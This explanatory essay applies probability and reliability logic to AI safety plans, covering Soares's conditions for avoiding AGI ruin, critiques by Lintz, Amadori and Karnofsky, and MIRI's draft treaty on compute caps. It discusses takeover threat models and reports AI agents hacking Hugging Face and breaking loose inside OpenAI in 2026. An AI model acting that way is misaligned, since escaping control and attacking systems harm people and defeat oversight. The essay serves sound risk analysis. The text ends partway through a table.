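# AI safety plans that need several conditions at once, and what layered safeguards can do about it

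## How conditions combine: all must hold, or one is enough

Plans for preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually have several parts, which can combine in two basic ways. Some plans work only if every part works. An international treaty to limit AI development, for example, achieves little if nobody can check whether the countries that signed it comply. In other plans, the parts back one another up, so one working part is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Comparing the two takes only elementary logic and probability, most of it familiar to reliability engineers, who study how often technical systems fail.

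Discussions of such plans often use four terms. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what its developers or humanity intend. Whose intentions count is an open question, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *Oversight* means detecting dangerous behavior by AI systems or their developers and being able to stop it. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. *P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

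People define "doom" differently, and a stricter definition gives a lower P(doom), so two people who expect the same future can give different figures. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) offers rough estimates of P(doom) over a few thousand years. Its definition of doom covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

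### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) gives the example of air, which is necessary for human life but not sufficient, since a person with plenty of air can still die of thirst. An uneventful scheduled flight from Calgary to Vancouver is sufficient for getting there but not necessary, since people can also go by train or car. Philosophers call a set of conditions individually necessary and jointly sufficient when each one is necessary and together they guarantee the outcome.

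Complete lists of that kind are hard to write for anything practical, though easy for a square. Swartz discusses a textbook that named five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: a working machine, good batteries, earphones plugged in, a sound tape with music on it, and correct use of the controls. The textbook called these jointly sufficient, but Swartz's students kept finding more, with no obvious limit. For example, the listener must not be deaf, and the tape must not be at the end of its reel. Good batteries were not even strictly necessary, because the player could get its power from a wall adapter instead.

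If a plan's list of conditions leaves out a necessary one, the probability that everything on the list holds is only an upper limit on the plan's probability of success. If the list includes a condition that something overlooked could replace, the same calculation can underestimate that probability.

In logic, a *conjunction* joins statements with "and" and is true only if all of them are true. A *disjunction* joins them with "or" and is true if one or more of them are true. A lamp hanging from a chain stays up only if every link holds. If it hangs instead from three ropes, each strong enough to carry it alone, it stays up as long as at least one rope holds. But if it takes all three ropes to carry the lamp, they work like a chain, because losing any one brings the lamp down.

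Engineers call the chain a series structure and the bundle a parallel structure. In an AI safety plan, a *conjunctive condition* is one of several conditions that must all hold for the plan to succeed, like a link in the chain. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop harm from an AI system. *Redundant safeguards* are like the ropes in the bundle, because any one that works prevents the harm. Stacking redundant safeguards is called defense in depth.

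### Multiplying probabilities

Two events are *independent* if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). For three independent conditions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them hold is therefore

P(all hold) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose a plan needs three conditions, and each holds with probability 0.8. Out of 1,000 attempts, the first condition holds in 800. The second holds in 80 percent of those, which leaves 640, and the third holds in 80 percent of those, which leaves 512. The plan therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about half the time, even though each condition is likely to hold.

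Redundant safeguards require one extra step, because the product rule applies to "and" and the question is now about "or". A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the step by turning the question around. Either at least one unit works or all of them fail, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. If the units work independently, they also fail independently, and the failure probabilities multiply:

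P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

If three safeguards each work with probability 0.8, the first fails in 200 of 1,000 attempts, the second also fails in 40 of those, and the third also fails in 8 of those 40. All three fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so at least one works with probability 0.992. A plan that needs only one of the safeguards to work therefore fails 8 times in 1,000, compared with 488 times for a plan that needs all three.

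The gap between needing every condition to hold and needing only one safeguard to work widens as their number grows. If each has a 0.8 probability of success, ten independent conditions all hold with a probability of about 0.107, while ten independent safeguards all fail about once in ten million attempts. For a 90 percent chance of overall success, three independent conditions that must all hold each need a probability of about 0.965, while three independent safeguards need only about 0.54 each if one is enough.

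If a plan needs every condition to hold, it can be no more likely to succeed than its least likely condition. A plan with one condition at a probability of 0.3 therefore succeeds with a probability of at most 0.3, however likely the other conditions are. Where one working safeguard is enough, the whole set is at least as reliable as its best safeguard. Both limits apply whether or not the parts are independent.

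Plenty of real systems are neither chains nor bundles. Some aircraft carry three copies of a control computer, and any two can outvote a third that errs, so the system needs two out of three. The US standards agency's handbook, NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, covers all such cases with an "r out of n" model, in which a system of n parts works as long as at least r of them do. Setting r equal to n gives the chain, and setting r to 1 gives the bundle. For two out of three at 0.8, add the probability that exactly two work to the probability that all three work:

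3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896

The answer must fall between 0.512 and 0.992 because the series structure is the worst possible arrangement of a given set of parts and the parallel structure is the best. Huseby and Dahl prove this in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications* for every system in which repairing a part never makes the whole worse, except trivial systems that always work or always fail.

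Chains and bundles also nest inside each other, and how they nest affects the plan's chance of success. Suppose a plan needs three conditions, each with a 0.8 probability of holding, and there are enough resources to duplicate everything once. If all six parts are independent, running two complete copies of the plan gives a success probability of 1 − 0.488 × 0.488, or about 0.762. Giving each condition its own backup instead raises each condition's probability to 0.96 and the plan's to about 0.885. Huseby and Dahl show that, in general, backing up the parts works better than backing up the whole. With separate backups, working parts from one copy can replace broken parts in the other.

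### When one condition affects another

All of these figures assume independence. Without it, the calculation needs *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For events A and B, P(B|A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), and a second application of the same step gives the *chain rule* for three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

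The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however the events are related. (If A is impossible, P(B|A) is undefined, but the conjunction still has probability zero.) The simple product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ is the special case in which the earlier events don't change the probabilities of the later ones.

When three cards are drawn in a row from a shuffled deck, each ace drawn makes the next one less likely. The chain rule accounts for this and gives the chance of three aces as 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50, or 1 in 5,525. The special case treats the draws as independent and gives 1/13 × 1/13 × 1/13, or 1 in 2,197, which is about two and a half times too high.

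Conditions can also make each other more likely. Suppose that A, B and C each have a probability of 0.8 taken alone, but that B rises to 0.9 if A holds, and C rises to 0.95 if A and B both hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684, compared with 0.512 if they were independent. Anyone who splits a plan into stages therefore has to estimate each stage's probability assuming the earlier stages have succeeded. Doing this carelessly is one source of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which an outcome looks improbable only because someone has split it into many stages and multiplied badly estimated probabilities.

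Events that occur together more often than independence would predict are *positively correlated*, which is the same as saying that P(B|A) is higher than P(B). Events that occur together less often, like the aces, are negatively correlated. Positive correlation pulls the two basic structures in opposite directions. In the extreme case, three parts at 0.8 always work together or fail together, and then they amount to a single part, however the designer has arranged them:

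| What success requires | Parts independent | Parts always work or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.512 | 0.8 |
| Any two of three | 0.896 | 0.8 |
| Any one of three | 0.992 | 0.8 |

The correlation makes the chain more likely to hold, but it raises the bundle's probability of total failure from 0.008 to 0.2, a factor of 25. Textbook warnings sometimes overlook this difference. TU Berlin's course page *System Reliability* cautions that its formulas for both structures become too optimistic when components fail together, for instance because they share a power supply. That is true for redundant parts, but for a chain the independence formula is too pessimistic. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page of engineering-software documentation, describes both effects correctly.

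The probability that several conditions all hold depends on how often their failures coincide, as well as on the probability of each. If each of three conditions holds with probability 0.8, the probability that all three hold could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. It is 0.4 if no two conditions ever fail together, because their 0.2 probabilities of failure then add up to 0.6, and 0.8 if all three always fail together.

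Showing that every pair of conditions is independent is also not enough to justify multiplying all their probabilities together. *ECE 313* (Sarwate, 2000) defines three events as mutually independent only if the product rule holds for each pair and for all three together. For example, in two tosses of a fair coin, let A be heads on the first toss, B heads on the second, and C the event that the tosses match. Any two of these events are independent, but all three occur together with probability 1/4, twice the 1/8 that multiplication gives, because C is certain when A and B both occur.

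### Conjunctive survival and disjunctive ruin

If an outcome has several necessary conditions, the failure of any one of them prevents it. Suppose humanity survives advanced AI if and only if A, B and C all hold, and call every other outcome ruin. Ruin then happens exactly when at least one of A, B and C fails. Calling survival *conjunctive* (all of several conditions must hold) is therefore the same claim as calling ruin *disjunctive* (any one of several events is enough), so the second description adds no evidence to the first.

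If survival requires three independent conditions, each with a 0.8 probability of holding, the probability of survival is 0.512. The probability of ruin, which takes only one failure, is 0.488. Adding the three failure probabilities gives 0.6, which is too high because it counts cases where two or three conditions fail more than once. Exactly one condition fails with probability 0.384, exactly two with probability 0.096, and all three with probability 0.008, for a total of 0.488.

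Saying that survival requires every condition to hold, or that one failure is enough for ruin, doesn't tell us how likely ruin is. If survival requires three independent conditions and each holds with probability 0.99, the probability of survival is about 0.97.

The equivalence also depends on the "if and only if". If A, B and C are only what one plan needs, the failure of any one of them defeats that plan, but humanity may still survive by another route. Cappelen and colleagues describe four such routes: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research that would make it so, the goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. In their model any one of the four is enough, so survival is disjunctive, while ruin is conjunctive because it requires all four to fail. A single route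 can still need several conditions at once. A ban, for instance, needs governments both to agree on it and to enforce it.

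## The argument that too many things must go right

Some people who expect AI to destroy humanity give a conjunctive reason for it: too many things would have to go right at once. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Humanity survives advanced AI only if each of several conditions holds.
2. Each of these conditions is uncertain.
3. The conditions depend on one another too weakly to lift the chance that all of them hold far above the product of their separate chances.
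4. Survival is therefore unlikely.

Premise 2 is too weak as it stands, because even a condition with a probability of 0.99 is uncertain. If three independent conditions are equally likely, the chance that all three hold is under 10 percent only when each has a probability below about 0.46. With ten such conditions, the threshold rises to about 0.79. A long list therefore lets the argument work with fairly mild doubts about each condition, but only if the conditions are all required and separate from one another.

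### Soares's list

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. When people asked how he could be so confident that events would follow the narrow path to catastrophe, Soares answered that most paths lead to ruin and only a few avoid it. He sorts the things that have to go right into three groups.

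The first group of conditions concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI to prevent catastrophe, and a leading organization must know of it and accept it. That organization must also have time to build, align and use the system. Soares thinks this very likely requires either a lead of several years or great restraint among all the competitors. Governments must also avoid blunders that would stop the effort.

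The second group of conditions concerns technical alignment. Alignment researchers must be central to AGI development. They must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and work on the problems productively. Either many people must be able to divide the work among themselves, or there must be a lot of time. Much of the work must also succeed before there is a real AGI to study, unless the world can delay deploying a misaligned AGI until the research is complete.

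The third group of conditions is about what happens inside the organization that develops the technology first. Its teams must care about alignment in the right way. Its management must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, probably under great social and time pressure, and its staff must notice warning signs. The team must not break up and take the technology elsewhere, or leak the technology or the insights behind it.

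The list has about fifteen conditions, and Soares calls it incomplete. He assigns no probabilities to them, but fifteen independent conditions with a probability of 0.86 each would be enough to bring the chance of survival down to about 10 percent. He calls the list a toy model, and it covers only misalignment, not deliberate misuse of AI. The 90 percent figure is his overall judgment, which the list helps to explain. A flaw in the list would therefore not refute the estimate, but the list also supports it less firmly than a calculation would.

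### Are the conditions necessary?

Soares grants two exceptions to premise 1. Some items can make up for others, so a good enough technical solution might compensate for poor team dynamics or a lack of global coordination. Humanity might also avoid the alignment problem altogether, for example by learning to run detailed copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. The chance of survival is at least as high as the chance of such an escape, however many conditions the list contains, though Soares thinks that chance is low.

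A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares had assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would inevitably defeat humanity. If people could catch and stop such a system, a failure of alignment would not have to be fatal. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the assumption. He argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, so abilities far above ours should be possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in about 72 hours and outclassed what people had learned in 2,500 years. He called this a strong hint, but not proof, that the same holds for work in the physical world. The assumption greatly affects the chance of ruin. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that someone deploys a misaligned AGI. The chance of ruin is then 90 percent if the AGI is certain to win, but 63 percent if its chance of winning is 70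 percent.

Alex Lintz, who had discussed the model with Soares, published a version that includes the trade-offs. Lintz explicitly assumes that deploying a misaligned AGI means doom. Success then depends on three "pillars": technical alignment research, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination among those able to deploy. Lintz suggests picturing a target of 100 points, to which the pillars might contribute 33, 33 and 34, or one might contribute 90 and the other two 5 each. Every pillar needs some minimum, since even a cheap and complete technical solution is useless until the leading developers adopt it.

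Lintz's scenarios show how far success on one pillar can make up for weakness in the others. In one, researchers stumble on a complete solution and send it to every lab, and the labs apply it despite fierce competition and poor leadership. In another, hardly anyone works on the right technical problem, and the United States and China fail to reach an agreement. But both governments understand the danger so well that neither deploys an AGI for fifty years, until copies of human minds running on computers solve the alignment problem. Partial success on two pillars may not be enough. In a third scenario, a lab has nearly finished an aligned system when it hears, wrongly, that a rival is about to deploy, so it deploys its own too early.

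An example shows how much it can matter whether every pillar is necessary or the pillars can substitute for one another. Suppose each pillar scores 20, 40 or 60 points, with equal probability and independently of the others. If each pillar must supply a third of the required total, a score of 20 on any of them makes the plan fail. The plan then succeeds in 8 of the 27 equally likely combinations, or 30 percent. If only the total matters, the plan fails only when all three pillars score 20, or when two score 20 and the third scores 40. That happens in 4 of the 27 combinations, so the plan succeeds in 85 percent of cases.

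If the three pillars always get the same score because they all depend on the same thing, both rules give a success probability of 67 percent. This dependence more than doubles the chance of success if every pillar is necessary, but lowers it if pillars can replace one another, because there is never a strong pillar to make up for a weak one. Soares and Lintz both accept that the items partly trade off and that they tend to succeed or fail together. Each of these facts makes the simple product too pessimistic, but the tendency to succeed or fail together also reduces how much the trade-offs improve the chance of success.

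The assumption that progress can be scored in points and added up is itself a guess. Lintz asks whether 50 percent success on a pillar means anything, and notes that the pillars affect each other. For example, a tool for reading an AI's intentions would be technical progress, and it would also make the deployment decision much easier.

The conditions are harder to trade against each other in Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Alex Amadori works at ControlAI, an organization that campaigns for international coordination on AI. The essay names three disasters that any plan for survival must avoid:

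- **War between nuclear powers.** A state that sees a rival about to build superintelligence expects to lose everything, so it has reason to attack first. Sabotage could escalate into strikes on power grids, an invasion and finally nuclear war.
- **Misaligned AI that kills everyone.** Competing developers make their systems only as safe as they need to be to stay usable, and that standard gives little assurance on new and more dangerous tasks.
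- **Permanent dictatorship.** Whoever controls a superintelligence could rule the world for good. Amadori expects this to be a government that seizes the project from the company that started it, however responsible the company was.

Soares and Lintz list ways to reach a good outcome, whereas Amadori's three conditions are parts of the outcome itself. A future without nuclear war, extinction or permanent dictatorship requires avoiding all three, so the conditions are strictly necessary, but only for success as Amadori defines it. A war between superpowers that left most people alive would fail that standard, but it would not count towards P(doom) unless it led to lasting disempowerment or destruction.

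All three conditions are strictly necessary, but they are not independent, so it would be wrong to multiply their separate probabilities. Progress on alignment makes dictatorship harder to prevent, because a dictator can't use an AI until it obeys somebody. Amadori introduces the danger of dictatorship by supposing that the alignment problem is on its way to being solved. The three conditions also tend to succeed or fail together, because the same competitive pressure affects them all. For that reason, Amadori proposes a single remedy: enough global coordination to stop or slow progress towards superintelligence, along with a wide public understanding of the dangers. If this is the only remedy, as Amadori believes, then the chance of meeting all three conditions can be no higher than the chance of achieving it.

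In the LessWrong discussion of *The Three Filters*, one commenter thought the list was presented far too confidently as covering every possibility, and was too dismissive of the friction and caution in real policymaking. A second described a scenario that would avoid the filters, in which one lab gains a decisive lead before anyone notices and also succeeds at alignment. Amadori replied that the winner would still have to take control of the world, which fails the third filter. Another participant argued that this scenario also needs several conditions at once, including the lead, the alignment solution, defense against spies, and a winner with good intentions.

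As that reply shows, almost any route to survival becomes a long list of conditions that must all hold once someone spells it out. A low probability for one route therefore shows little unless the other routes are just as unlikely. Amadori's own remedy, a ban, can be broken down in the same way. One commenter argued that a ban would give way to the same competitive pressures as the other plans, and was more fragile because a single secret project anywhere could defeat it. A defender of the ban conceded that it would not last forever, but expected it to provide decades of extra time.

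In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori also applied the filters to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and found that it failed all three. Amadori argued that a coalition of democracies racing for the lead, as Amodei suggests, would still have to cut corners on safety, and its rivals would still have reason to strike first. One commenter objected that Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for government power to block the release of dangerous models. A pass-or-fail test gives no credit for measures like these, which could lower one risk without removing it. Such a test is right for a proposal offered as a complete plan, but too strict for one contribution among many, since several partial measures could together do what none of them does alone.

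### How unlikely is each condition?

Nobody can check premise 2 against a track record, because superintelligence hasn't arrived yet. Soares bases his case for low probabilities on how institutions behave now. He points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He adds that technical work on AGI alignment is a tiny fraction of the AI field, and that most of it doesn't seem to him to address the lethal problems at all.

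He also suspects that people overrate the conditions they know least about. Technical researchers see the disarray in their own area but assume that policy work is going well, while policy experts assume the same about technical work. If he is right, multiplying estimates from a specialist in each area would give a lower probability than asking any one person about the whole plan.

Most of these observations are signs of one thing, how competently humanity deals with large new dangers. If each condition is unlikely because institutions are generally incompetent, then the conditions share a cause and are not independent. The best evidence for premise 2 is therefore also evidence against premise 3.

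### General competence as a shared cause

Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he expected critics to accuse him of committing a version of it in favor of doom. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, and he names competence as the shared cause. A world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. He says that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

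Suppose, with figures that are illustrative and not Soares's own, that there is a 30 percent chance of a competent world, in which each condition holds with probability 0.95. In an incompetent world, each holds with probability 0.2. Within either kind of world the conditions are independent. Averaged over the two, a single condition holds with probability

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.425

Anyone who treated three such conditions as independent would calculate 0.425 × 0.425 × 0.425, or 7.7 percent. The correct method works out each world separately and then combines them:

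0.3 × 0.95³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.257 + 0.006 = 0.263

The true probability is therefore about 26 percent, more than three times the product, and almost all of it comes from the competent world. With ten conditions, the product is 0.02 percent and the true probability is 18 percent, roughly 900 times higher.

The chain rule shows where the difference comes from. The first condition holds with probability 0.425. If it holds, the chance that the world is competent rises from 30 to 67 percent, which raises the probability of the second condition to 0.70. If the second also holds, the chance of a competent world rises to 91 percent and the probability of the third condition to 0.88. Multiplying 0.425 by 0.70 and 0.88 gives about 0.26 again. If the first condition fails instead, the chance of a competent world drops to under 3 percent, and the probability of the second condition falls to 0.22.

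Changing the chance of a competent world, and leaving the other figures alone, gives these results:

| Chance of a competent world | Each condition holds | Three hold together | Product for three | Ten hold together | Product for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 5% | 1.3% | 3% | under 0.0001% |
| 30% | 42.5% | 26% | 7.7% | 18% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 65% | 52% | 27% | 36% | 1.3% |

In this model, the chance of a competent world matters far more than the number of conditions. Going from three conditions to ten lowers the true chances that all of them hold by about a third, while the estimates made by multiplying their separate probabilities fall far more. With three conditions, the probability of ruin is above 90 percent only if the chance of a competent world is under about 11 percent. Soares's pessimism about survival is therefore mostly pessimism about competence. The one thing he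 names that could bring down his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

His minimum for the chance of survival is somewhat less secure than he suggests. A competent world in this model still fails each condition 5 percent of the time, so its chance of meeting them all also shrinks as the list grows. With fifty conditions, the overall chance that all hold falls to about 2 percent. The minimum stands only if a competent world handles practically everything on the list, or if the extra conditions mostly restate earlier ones and so are very likely to hold once those do.

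In 2022 Soares also dismissed the hope that a "warning shot", a frightening but limited AI accident, would make the world more competent. He argued that the pandemic had been a kind of warning shot too, and that the response had been poor. A partial test of this argument came in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares took some hope from the attack, since it had shown the public part of what he warns about, with no known lasting harm.

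The same events are also evidence of incompetence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out that agents had been breaking loose inside OpenAI since May. They write that the company gave an account of this only at the end of July, and that in August the situation turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. Soares remained pessimistic overall. In October he put the chance that humanity does not have another decade at more than 50 percent, though he added that he did not think this was inevitable. The new figure doesn't show that he has become more hopeful since 2022, because his earlier one covered a lifetime rather than a decade.

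### Succeeding with a poor performance

Holden Karnofsky agrees with much of Soares's description of the world but rejects his conclusion. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Success without dignity* (Karnofsky, 2023), he imagined a future in which the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 percent. He thinks luck could be enough, and that the burden of proof falls on anyone who is certain it couldn't.

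Karnofsky's route to survival has two stages. In the first, developers build AI systems of roughly human ability that are safe enough to do useful work. He thinks this may take only luck and fairly simple measures, such as training some AIs to find faults in others, rigorously testing systems for bad behavior, and training systems on information about their own internal states. In the second stage, large numbers of these systems work on alignment, monitoring and security, so that safe systems outnumber dangerous ones before anyone builds a superintelligence. Karnofsky grants that many readers will find this vague and wishful, and that they may be right.

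He expects the effort to look like a "dumpster fire", with good measures left unused, standards that companies can game, and reckless people even at the best labs. But he thinks most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, also look like this up close. Flawed measures can still help, just as a bed net with large holes may still keep someone from catching malaria.

By July 2025, when he recorded *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky had become more hopeful about the outcome but less impressed by how people were handling AI. He rated humanity's handling of it at close to 0 out of 10, but thought a happy ending probable even if people did a horrible job. The episode's summary gives his odds as roughly even. He has a financial interest, since he works for a company that is racing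 to build AGI and his wife is its president. Amadori's employer campaigns for the one remedy that Amadori thinks can work.

Karnofsky and Soares both think the world is handling AI badly. In the model with two kinds of world, they disagree about how often things turn out well in an incompetent world, not about how likely a competent one is. If three conditions are necessary and each holds with probability 0.2 in an incompetent world, all three hold there less than 1 percent of the time. If that probability is instead 0.8, because the technical problems may turn out to be easy, all three hold there 51 percent of the time.

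Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, said survival seemed unlikely to him because so many separate risks follow one another: misaligned AI, misuse, seizures of power by people, and dangerous inventions. Solving one need not solve the next. Karnofsky answered that capable and cooperative AI systems would help with all the later problems, and that a few months of their labor might amount to thousands or even millions of years of human work. On this view, success with the first problem would be a shared cause of success with the others. Soares has a different shared cause in mind, general competence. Karnofsky added that many of the later problems could go badly without ending civilization, in which case solving them isn't necessary for survival.

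This answer is stronger the longer AI systems stay near human ability. Karnofsky thinks AI reached the level of a dull person around 2023. He sees it as good news that researchers had already had two and a half years to study systems that were capable enough to be interesting but not capable enough to take over, because some early writers had expected AI to pass from that level to genius and beyond almost instantly. One commenter on *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's case, estimated that three years of working with near-human AGIs before they became clearly superintelligent would make a takeover look about a third as likely.

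Another dispute is over how much partial progress helps. If ten independent conditions are all necessary, raising the probability of each from 50 to 60 percent lifts the chance of success only from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, while raising each from 80 to 90 percent lifts it from 11 to 35 percent. Karnofsky calls this shape, flat at first and then steep, the "logistic success curve", and he doubts that humanity is stuck on the flat part. He traces the opposing view to a belief that an advanced AI will ruthlessly pursue some goal, so that it must have exactly the right one. He thinks an AI can have many flawed desires, as people do, and still do useful work without trying to take over the world. Greenblatt (2025) also sees a gradual slope. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, his estimates of the risk of AI takeover run from 7 percent, in the plan with the most political will behind it,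 to 75 percent where there is almost no dedicated effort.

All of these figures are personal judgments, and the same facts can support either side. Soares treats the pandemic as proof that institutions fail at nearly everything when a new danger arrives, so he considers it unlikely that every condition will be met. Karnofsky agrees that much of the policy response was useless or harmful, but he points out that vaccines came quickly and greatly reduced the danger, which he takes to show that one strong success can make up for many failures. Whose analogy is better depends on whether anything could reduce the danger from a misaligned superintelligence as much as vaccines reduced the danger from the virus, and we can't learn that from the pandemic.

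## A test case: limiting AI development through coordination, oversight and compute limits

The conditions on Soares's list are broad, so people could argue about whether one of them had failed. A draft treaty is easier to test, because a reader can remove one provision at a time and see what is left. Researchers at MIRI, which Soares leads, have written one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The agreement mostly covers coordination, one of Lintz's three pillars, and would give researchers more time to work on the technical pillar.

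MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the AI race as a coordination problem. Nobody gains from a superhuman machine that goes rogue, but more capable AI brings benefits before that point, so each developer is reluctant to stop alone.

### What the draft requires

The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. At first these two would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act only when all members agree.

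The central rule is a cap on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission.

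To enforce the cap, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) into facilities that it declares to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to these facilities. They would check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning work that operators report. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

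The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The coalition would rely on national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections" to uncover secret projects. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad, and a country facing a challenge inspection would have to open the suspicious site within 24 hours.

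A country under suspicion has five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the facility, whether or not the offender has joined. A country may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

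### Which parts have a backup?

The draft agreement cannot work without both the United States and China. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues expect that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If another country refused to join, the coalition could respond with export controls, sanctions and finally force. The agreement needs each capable country either to join or to be unable to continue development.

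The plan requires both detecting violations and acting on them, but there are several ways to do each. If chip records don't reveal a hidden data center, a whistleblower might still report it, and an attack might stop the project if sanctions fail.

Chip tracking and inspections are weaker backups for each other than they seem. Inspectors need credible information before they can visit a site, and chip records are a main source of it. The Council must also approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so under the current draft either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run independent verification and giving them all the coalition's data. Inspections also can't fully replace tracking, because nobody can check how a chip is being used without knowing where it is.

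### How better algorithms wear away the cap

The cap limits computation, but the danger comes from what the finished system can do, and better algorithms produce more capability with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 81 over four years. A cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to stay outside the declared facilities, would need about two years to train a system with 10²⁴ FLOP. After four years of such progress, the same cluster could train an equally capable system in nine days.

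To keep up, the coalition would have to lower its limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Small clusters are also much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to around two years of progress at the usual rate.

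The draft restricts both research and compute because capabilities could keep growing through either one if it were left uncontrolled. If some research continues despite the ban, the coalition can compensate by lowering the compute cap, but only for a while. Eventually the cap would be so low that the coalition would have to monitor home computers.

Another option is to cap model quality instead of computation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Such a limit would still constrain developers after algorithms improved. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it would help, though less than other measures. Developers could game the score, and, as Pachocki acknowledges, it misses advances outside pretraining,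 the first stage of training. His data also show pretraining results improving much faster over the past year or so. More compute could explain part of that, but the threefold trend may now be too low.

### The agreement as a formula

If somebody will eventually try to cheat, the halt holds only if all five of these lines are true:

- the United States and China take part, AND
- every other capable country joins OR the coalition stops its project, AND
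- chip tracking reveals violations OR inspections based on tips do, AND
- members act on what they find, AND
- the research ban works OR the coalition lowers the cap in time.

Some illustrative numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose the two leading powers take part with probability 0.5, and members act on violations with probability 0.8. Other countries join with probability 0.7, and the coalition can stop those that don't with probability 0.6, so the second line holds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If tracking works with probability 0.8 and inspections with 0.7, at least one does with probability 0.94. If the research ban works with probability 0.6 and lower caps with 0.5, the last line comes to 0.8. Treating everything as independent gives

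0.5 × 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

Removing one part at a time then gives these results:

| Part removed | What is left to do its job | Chance that the halt holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 26% |
| Inspections | Chip tracking | 23% |
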